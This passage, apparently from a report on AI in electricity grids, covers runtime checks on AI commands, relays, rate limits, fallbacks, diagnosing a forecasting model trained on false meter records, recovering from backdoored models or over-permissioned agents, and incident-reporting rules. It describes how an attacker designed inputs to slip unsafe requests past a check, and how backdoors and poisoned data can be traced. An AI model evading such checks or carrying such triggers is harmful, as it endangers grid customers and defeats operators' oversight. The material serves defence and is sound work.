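As the margins grew, the check's refusals of safe requests increased faster than its refusals of unsafe ones. Asking the same source again was almost useless, because an attacker who controls the source can repeat the false reading. Independent readings helped only moderately when the check used them only to look for disagreement, because a small false shift can fall within a meter's normal error. They helped much more when the check used them to recalculate the final voltage.

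Refusing 22% of safe requests all day would be a serious drawback, but every safe request in the study was within 1% of the limit. Without the trial, the check refused 56% of safe requests within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit and only 1% of those at least three-quarters of a point away. A utility could therefore take the extra readings only when a request is close to the limit. More meters gave better protection but more false refusals. With 16 meters, the full check approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and refused 37% of safe ones.

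An attacker who knows how the check works can get more unsafe requests through. In a separate test, attacks designed for the full check at first got 87% of unsafe requests through, because the check still used some of the plants' data to predict the rise in voltage. Xia changed it to predict the rise from the operator's own commands, which cut the figure to 20%. Every input to a check therefore needs an independent source, including the inputs to its predictions. The test covered only certain kinds of attack, so others could get more than 20% through.

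Some ordinary mistakes were harder to remove. Local networks deliver power on three separate conductors, called phases, and utilities' records sometimes list a solar plant on the wrong one. When that happened, the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the full check approved 12%. The smart meters offered less protection here because the utility used the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter was on.

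The calculation at the meters takes about 0.2 milliseconds, but getting a reading from a smart meter on request takes minutes, so this kind of check suits a gradual increase in solar exports, not an emergency. The study also covered only one network, in steady conditions.

A further experiment tested whether the check has to be compulsory. When it was optional, two Claude models called it as a tool in 93% and 100% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce their violations, almost all of which were due to errors in the check. But a simple program that never called the check caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory. A careful agent may need little enforcement, but a utility can't assume that a defective agent will be careful. The compulsory check also blocked all of this program's requests, including the safe ones.

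### Protection relays that don't depend on the AI

If a bad command gets past the check, a protection relay may still limit the damage. It takes its own measurements and needs no forecast, state estimate or approval from the control centre.

In the two-line example, the remaining line carries 120 megawatts but is rated for 100. Lines can usually stand a moderate overload for a while, so an operator may have time to reconnect the other line. If nobody does and the overloaded line has overload protection, a relay will eventually disconnect it. This saves the line but leaves the town without power. Relays protect equipment and stop faults from spreading, but they can't replace a check that would have prevented the outage.

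Relays provide a separate layer of defence only if the AI can't change their settings and doesn't share a defect with them, such as a vulnerable library or a faulty instrument transformer that feeds both the relays and SCADA. Separating control systems from safety systems can stop the AI from changing the settings, but it doesn't remove a shared defect.

AI should not be able to change relay settings, which is one reason for caution about "dynamic protection", in which AI adjusts protection as conditions change. Stewart and colleagues include it in their highest-consequence category. A practical compromise would let software choose among a few groups of settings that engineers have tested, while a simple backup relay keeps its own fixed settings.

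### Different software for the same job

Another possible defence is to have two or more separately written programs do the same job. A check from one company could supervise a controller from another, or three programs could vote on each action. The benefit depends on whether the programs fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version was run on a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults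 behind these shared failures.

Programmers tend to make similar mistakes when a specification is ambiguous or part of a problem is difficult. Similarly, many of the inverter makers in the Blue Cut case misread the same NERC standard. Voting can then make things worse, because two programs with the same mistake will outvote the one that is right.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that they tested only the claim that separately written versions fail independently. They did not show that using several versions is worthless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton, who found that multiple versions can make a system more reliable even when their failures are related.

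Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of unsafe commands. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of unsafe commands will get past both. If half of the commands that one check misses also get past the other, 2.5% will get past both. That is ten times the independent figure, but still half of what either check would miss alone.

The same question now applies to AI-written programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most studies of such code measure its correctness or diversity. Two programs can look very different and still fail on the same input, so a utility that has two language models each write a check shouldn't assume the checks will fail independently.

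Stewart and colleagues recommend using models with different designs or keeping traditional controls as a backup. The traditional backup is probably the better choice for a small utility. If an archive contains a wrong transformer ratio, two neural networks trained on it can both learn the error. A fixed rule that reads a local voltmeter has no training data, so if it is also wrong, it is probably wrong for a different reason.

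### Limiting how fast a mistake can spread

A rate limit restricts how many commands a component can send, or how much it can change, in a given time. Suppose a defective agent has access to breakers at 20 substations and sends one command a second. It could open a breaker at every site in 20 seconds. If separate software allows only one command every ten minutes, operators have ten minutes after the first mistake to notice it and switch the agent off.

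A rate limit also makes the N-1 rule more useful, because it can give operators time to adjust the grid after one bad command before the next one causes a second loss.

The same idea works for quantities. If a controller can change a battery's output by no more than 5 megawatts a minute, a wrong command to go from supplying 20 megawatts to absorbing 20 will take eight minutes. That delay could be harmful in a real emergency, though, so engineers may need a separate emergency response that bypasses the AI. A rate limit also doesn't protect against a single disastrous command or a small error that continues for weeks.

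Staged rollout limits how many devices can fail together. Suppose a manufacturer has an update for 10,000 inverters, each producing 0.05 megawatts, and the update makes them shut down whenever the voltage dips. If all of them have it, the next dip removes 500 megawatts from the grid. If only 100 have it, the manufacturer learns about the problem after a loss of 5 megawatts.

The trial has to last until such a dip occurs, or engineers have to recreate one in a laboratory. A planted defect is harder to catch this way, because the attacker can wait to trigger it until every device has the update. If the update fixes a known security flaw, a slow rollout also leaves devices exposed for longer, so urgent fixes may justify updating more devices at a time.

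Utilities can increase an AI system's authority in stages too. Stewart and colleagues suggest first running it beside the existing system, then letting it make recommendations that people approve, and finally letting it control particular functions by itself. They give 99% correct recommendations as an example of a standard for advancing to the next stage. For a controller that acts every 15 minutes, that would still mean about one wrong action a day. A utility should set the standard by how much harm a wrong action could do, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

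They also suggest that utilities can relax some automatic checks as trust grows. This seems unwise for checks that use almost no resources, since a year without an error is weak evidence that a component will work in rare conditions.

### Human approval and the speed of grid events

Human approval works best when there is time to think. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour in 2003, but on 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, from the German technology site heise, reports that three incidents removed 2.2 gigawatts of supply within 20 seconds, after which excessive voltage caused more and more equipment to shut down.

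If an operator had needed two minutes to review a proposed action, any approval would have come after the blackout. CISA and its partners similarly warn that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. The type of approval therefore has to suit the time available.

| Decision | Time available | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | A relay with settings that engineers approved earlier |
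| Respond to a sudden voltage or frequency problem | Seconds | Conventional automation with tested settings |
| Make routine voltage adjustments | Minutes | AI within approved bounds, with a runtime check |
| Open a line for maintenance | Hours or days | Approval by an operator who has independent information |
| Change a relay's settings | Usually days | Review by a protection engineer |

Even when operators have several minutes for each decision, there may be too many decisions to review. If a local network has 500 devices and the AI adjusts each one every 15 minutes, it makes 48,000 adjustments a day. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take 133 hours. Operators can instead approve the range within which the AI may act, such as keeping voltage between 98% and 102% of nominal, and review only the exceptions.

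When people do review a decision, the information they have matters as much as the time. In the two-line example, an operator who sees 40 megawatts on each line will make the same mistake as the runtime check. A reading from another source, such as the total from customers' meters, would help more than a second person looking at the same screen.

Waiting for approval can also do harm when the AI is right. If a line is overloaded and the AI proposes a good remedy, every minute of review prolongs the overload. Utilities could reduce this delay by approving certain responses in advance, after simulating them under many conditions. The software would still have to confirm that current conditions resemble the simulated ones.

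### What the fallback should do

A check that blocks a command needs a safe fallback. Leaving the equipment alone is often right, but if a line rated at 100 megawatts already carries 110 and the AI proposes a bad remedy, blocking the command leaves the line overloaded. The fallback might then be to reduce a particular generator's output by an amount engineers calculated in advance, and to alert an operator.

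For voltage control, each transformer can keep a simple backup rule that raises its tap when local voltage falls below 98% of nominal and lowers it when voltage rises above 102%. The rule won't coordinate devices as efficiently as a good AI controller, but it needs only a local measurement. It can take over if the AI's commands stop arriving, fall outside the approved bounds or fail the runtime check.

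A forecasting model can have a fallback too, such as demand on the same day last week, corrected for temperature. If the fallback's typical error is 4% and the AI's is 2%, a town that uses 1,000 megawatts might need roughly 20 megawatts more in reserve while the AI is off. Knowing in advance how much extra reserve they would need makes it easier for operators to switch off a model they distrust.

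Stewart and colleagues describe "watchdog" programs that some utilities use to monitor an AI system's input data and processing time. A watchdog can detect when a model has stopped or is receiving bad data, and then start the fallback. Like other health checks, it would probably miss plausible but wrong answers, so the check on commands is still needed.

Switching to the fallback can disturb the grid if many devices do it together. Shutting down may be a cautious response for one inverter, but it was a bad one during the Blue Cut fire, when inverters supplying hundreds of megawatts of solar power shut down at the same time. Suppose 1,000 batteries, each charging at 50 kilowatts, lose contact with their AI controller. If they all stop charging at once, demand falls by 50 megawatts. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes before stopping, demand falls by about 5 megawatts a minute.

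The fallback also needs regular use, because a broken one may look normal until it has to take over, as with the blocking signal in a relay scheme. A utility could run each function on its fallback for a few hours every month. Manual operation needs the same practice and enough trained staff.

Once the fallback is running, the AI shouldn't resume control automatically as soon as one output looks normal. The defect might still be there, and repeated switching between the AI and the fallback could move equipment back and forth. An engineer should find out why the system switched to the fallback before turning the AI on again.

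All of this depends on being able to turn off the AI without losing the equipment it runs on. CISA and its partners advise buyers to specify in their contracts when AI features can be disabled, and to keep that control with the operator. They also suggest asking whether a product can work without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud. A utility should test the product with the AI off and with the cloud disconnected before installing it, because the vendor may have designed it assuming the AI would always be available.

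## Diagnosis, recovery and legal duties

Suppose that on a sunny April day, voltage at the far end of a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers, stays at 106% of nominal for 90 minutes, above the 105% limit. A model uses weather data to forecast the output of a solar plant at that end. A controller then uses the forecast to set the substation's tap changer so that voltage there should be 104%. No relay has tripped, and no alarm indicates a cause.

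Staff should first switch the feeder to its fallback and copy the logs and the model file, because a restart can erase evidence. They can then inspect the physical equipment before the software, since ordinary faults are more common and usually quicker to check.

### Tracing the voltage problem

A voltage meter that reads 106% while its neighbours read 104% is probably faulty. In this case, 14 of the 15 customer meters nearby agree, so the high voltage was real. The position log shows that the tap changer, which can cause high voltage if it sticks, moved as commanded to a setting that gave 103% at the substation. The command itself was therefore wrong.

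Engineers next replay the logged weather data through the installed model, which reproduces the logged forecast of 1.0 megawatt. The utility retrains the model on the first of each month and keeps the old versions, so engineers can run the same data through those too. The March version forecasts 1.8 megawatts and the February version 2.9.

A physical calculation shows which forecast was closest. When a plant sends power back towards the substation, voltage rises along the line. Ignoring reactive power, the rise as a share of nominal voltage is roughly

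rise ≈ PR / V²

Here P is the power in megawatts, R is the line's resistance in ohms and V is its nominal voltage in kilovolts. With R = 1 and V = 10, each megawatt raises the voltage by 1%. The voltage rose from 103% to 106%, so the plant must have been sending about 3 megawatts, yet its meter recorded only 1. Drift monitoring had found nothing because the utility had been comparing low forecasts with equally low readings.

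The last step is to list everything that changed since the system last worked properly, including software versions, settings, account permissions and physical work. A work order shows that a crew replaced the plant's meter on 10 February. Nobody updated the scaling factor, so the archive has recorded a third of the true output ever since. In a case of accidental data poisoning, the March version was trained on nearly three weeks of false records and the April version on seven.

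Other findings would have pointed elsewhere:

| Finding | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The tap changer didn't follow its command | The equipment or its communication link |
| No plausible solar output explains the voltage rise | The utility's records of the line |
| Every stored model version gives the same wrong forecast | The live inputs, or a defect older than all the versions |
| The installed model doesn't reproduce its own logged forecast | An altered model file, a changed library or an incomplete log |
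| The equipment received a command that the controller never issued | Another program, agent or account |

If the model and a library changed in the same week, engineers can run the old model with the new library and the new model with the old one. The error will usually appear only in the combination that includes the defect.

Investigators can look for a backdoor by replacing one group of logged inputs at a time with values from a similar day. If a change that should hardly matter moves the forecast from 1.0 to 2.9 megawatts, the original values may contain a trigger. Kaneko's method could then use the logged inputs as examples to reconstruct the backdoor.

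Replay is less reliable for language models. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different replies. Engineers may have to run each replay many times and compare how often the bad answer appears. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the version that gave the answer may no longer exist.

### Records that must already exist

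Each step of this diagnosis depends on records that the utility made before the event.

| Record | What it allows engineers to do |
|---|---|
| Every model input and output, with the time | Replay the event |
| Commands sent and equipment positions | Separate a bad command from a mechanical fault |
| Every model version and the libraries it ran with | Find when the behaviour changed |
| A fixed copy of the data used for each training run | Find which models learned from false records |
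| Account permissions and who changed them | Find out what an agent or intruder could have done |
| Work orders and changes to settings | Connect a data error to a physical cause |
| An approved copy of settings and software | Restore the system to a state that staff trust |

The agencies recommend logging inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI an identity in the logs separate from those of people and ordinary machines. They also advise operators to list their AI components and the other components that rely on them. The clocks on all these systems need to agree, and the AI's account shouldn't be able to edit the logs.

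Storage is rarely the obstacle to keeping a forecasting model's records. If a model reads 400 numbers of 8 bytes each every 15 minutes, a year of inputs takes up about 112 megabytes. Old versions of a large model take more space, and a vendor may refuse to provide them. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid incident in which the problems include delayed diagnosis and unclear responsibility between vendor and operator. A contract can specify in advance who keeps each record and how quickly the vendor must hand it over.

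### Recovery from each kind of defect

Restarting the controller wouldn't help in this example, because it would load the same model. Nor would a new controller with the same software.

Recovery from **poisoned data** starts with the first false record, which may be much older than the first visible problem. The table shows what each version would have done on the day of the incident, with the plant producing 3 megawatts:

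| Model version | Forecast | Substation voltage | Voltage at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.9 MW | 101.1% | 104.1% |
| March | 1.8 MW | 102.2% | 105.2% |
| April | 1.0 MW | 103.0% | 106.0% |

Going back one version, to the March model, would leave the voltage above the limit because that model was also trained on false records. The February version works, though it lacks the most recent weeks of training. Engineers should correct the scaling factor and the archive before they retrain, or the error will return on 1 May. They also have to find every other model that used the same records.

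A **compromised model** may have no clean earlier version. If somebody altered the file after delivery, the utility can restore the original and confirm its hash. If the supplier's original already contained a backdoor, every version may have it, and further training may not remove it. The utility then needs a model trained from scratch on trustworthy data, and must rely on the fallback until that model is ready. It should also fix whatever let the bad file in, such as a stolen signing key, because the next update could otherwise bring the defect back.

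Fixing a **vulnerable library** usually requires new firmware, which may take months to arrive, so staff should isolate the device immediately. The fix doesn't undo changes an intruder has already made, so engineers should also compare relay settings with the approved copies, look for unfamiliar accounts and change passwords. Backups and spare devices often contain the old library. If a relay fails a year later and a crew replaces it with a spare that nobody has updated, the flaw returns.

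For an **over-permissioned agent**, staff should first revoke its passwords, access keys and open sessions, because a thief can use them even while the agent is off. If the agent shared an engineer's account, the engineer needs another way to log in before staff revoke the old one. Staff can then list every action the account took and reverse the harmful ones. For the maintenance assistant with access to 200 relays, that means checking all 200. Staff also need to check the agent's saved notes and source documents, since a false instruction there would mislead it again. The agent should return only after these steps, with a new account that has narrower permissions.

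Whatever the defect was, the repaired system should correctly handle the inputs logged during the incident before it controls equipment again. Passing this test shows that it handles that event, but a different trigger or a second group of false records could still make it fail.

### How ready operators are

Switching off one AI model normally means going back to conventional automation. If the defect affects SCADA itself, people may have to run the equipment by hand. In the *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, published on 10 November by the SANS Institute, a security training company, only 15% of the 696 practitioners said their critical processes could fully sustain safe manual operation for more than 48 hours without central control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

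On a power grid, much of the difficulty is staffing. To keep two people at each of 60 substations in 12-hour shifts, a utility would need 240 trained people a day. A utility that normally runs its substations remotely may not have that many. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

Senior executives were more confident. In a separate survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's business network were fully compromised. Hinton (2026) cautions in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS didn't say how many leaders replied. Leaders also reported that only 58% of their incident exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, although they would have to run the equipment.

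Testing recovery plans may help organisations recover faster. Of all respondents, 27% thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46% of those that tested their plans at least once a year and fully included control systems in their recovery planning. These are estimates, not measured recoveries, and organisations that test may simply have more money and staff. Only 29% tested annually, and 16% had never formally tested.

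In the previous year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), 22% of 330 respondents had an incident, and 19% of incidents took more than a month to remedy. That 19% is only about 14 cases if each affected respondent described one incident. Two-thirds of organisations had backups or failover for OT, but only a third tested or simulated recovery.

Energy companies made up only 20% of the 2025 sample, and companies that sell industrial security products sponsored the 2026 survey. Both surveys also concern cyber incidents, which give staff a reason to start a recovery plan, while a wrong forecast may not.

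### Rules that bind utilities and vendors

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for owners and operators of the North American bulk power system, which is roughly the high-voltage grid and its larger generators. Most of the detailed requirements apply to systems rated medium or high impact. The standards generally don't cover local distribution, so they probably wouldn't apply to the feeder in the example.

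CIP-010, the standard on software records, also requires utilities to authorise changes to covered systems. They must verify the source and integrity of new software when the supplier provides a way to do so. CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for supply chain risks in new purchases, including how vendors disclose vulnerabilities and connect remotely. The standard binds the utility, so the vendor has to cooperate only if its contract requires it.

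CIP-015 will require utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved it in June 2025, but compliance starts in October 2028 for control centres and in October 2030 for other covered sites. This monitoring could reveal an agent that suddenly contacts 200 relays, but not a bad forecast in an ordinary file.

US rules for reporting cyber incidents are changing. Under CIP-008, utilities already have to report certain security incidents within an hour of identifying them. A broader 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), sets deadlines of 72 hours for substantial incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA missed its September target for finalizing the CIRCIA rule. It sent the final rule to the White House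 on 1 October, with the question of who must report still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

The new rule will add to existing duties. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

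Three EU laws matter most here:

| Law | Who it binds | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large electricity companies | Manage security risks, including suppliers; send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | National laws were due by October 2024, and many countries were late |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents within 24 hours; later, design products securely and provide updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
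| AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight | Originally 2 August 2026 for uses in electricity supply |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as electricity supply, the duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Companies should check the current text before relying on the original date.

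The AI Act treats AI in electricity supply as high-risk only when it is a "safety component", meaning that it protects people, property or the physical integrity of the system. A model that decides when to disconnect a dangerous line could qualify, but one that forecasts demand or schedules maintenance probably wouldn't.

Rules specific to AI on the grid are rare. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the US electric sector had no widespread regulation of AI, and that many smaller utilities had adopted cloud technology quickly because they were less closely regulated. New York's twice-yearly reporting on AI use is a recent exception. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, as is the agencies' 2026 advice on zero trust.

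Binding rules may reduce harm. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. The comparison is weak because the sample has so few incidents and regulated sites may differ in other ways.

### Reporting a failure that involved no intruder

Most US rules on cyber incidents are written for unauthorised acts. CIRCIA's definition requires harm to a system or its information "without lawful authority", and CIP-008 covers malicious acts and suspicious events. An accidental error in a scaling factor doesn't seem to meet either definition, however much damage it causes. But some triggers for DOE-417, the US Department of Energy's emergency form, are physical effects that count whatever their cause, such as more than 50,000 customers losing power for at least an hour.

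NIS2 is broader because it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, whether or not it was malicious. The company must state in its first warning whether it suspects a malicious act. A model failure could therefore count, but only if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

The table applies these definitions to three versions of the feeder event. No regulator appears to have ruled on such a case, so the answers are provisional.

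| Rule | Scaling error, 90 minutes at 106% | Scaling error, 60,000 customers lose power for two hours | Intruder alters training data, no outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | No | No | Only if it affects a covered system |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | No | No | If the utility is covered and the incident is substantial |
| DOE-417 | No | Yes | If it could affect reliability |
| NIS2 | Probably not | Probably yes | If it could cause severe harm |

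The AI Act also covers malfunctions that aren't caused by an attack. Once its high-risk duties apply, a provider will have to report a malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the three versions clearly reaches that level. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty concerns security, so a manufacturer probably wouldn't have to report a model that is merely inaccurate.

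Whether a utility has to report can therefore depend on its diagnosis. A scaling error and deliberately altered records can produce the same voltage, but under CIRCIA only the deliberate change could be reportable. A utility that can't replay the event may never learn which one occurred. If it finds an accidental defect with minor effects, US federal incident rules generally don't require it to warn other users of the same model. Voluntary sharing only partly makes up for this, since only 22% of participants in the 2025 SANS survey actively contributed information to their industry's sharing groups.
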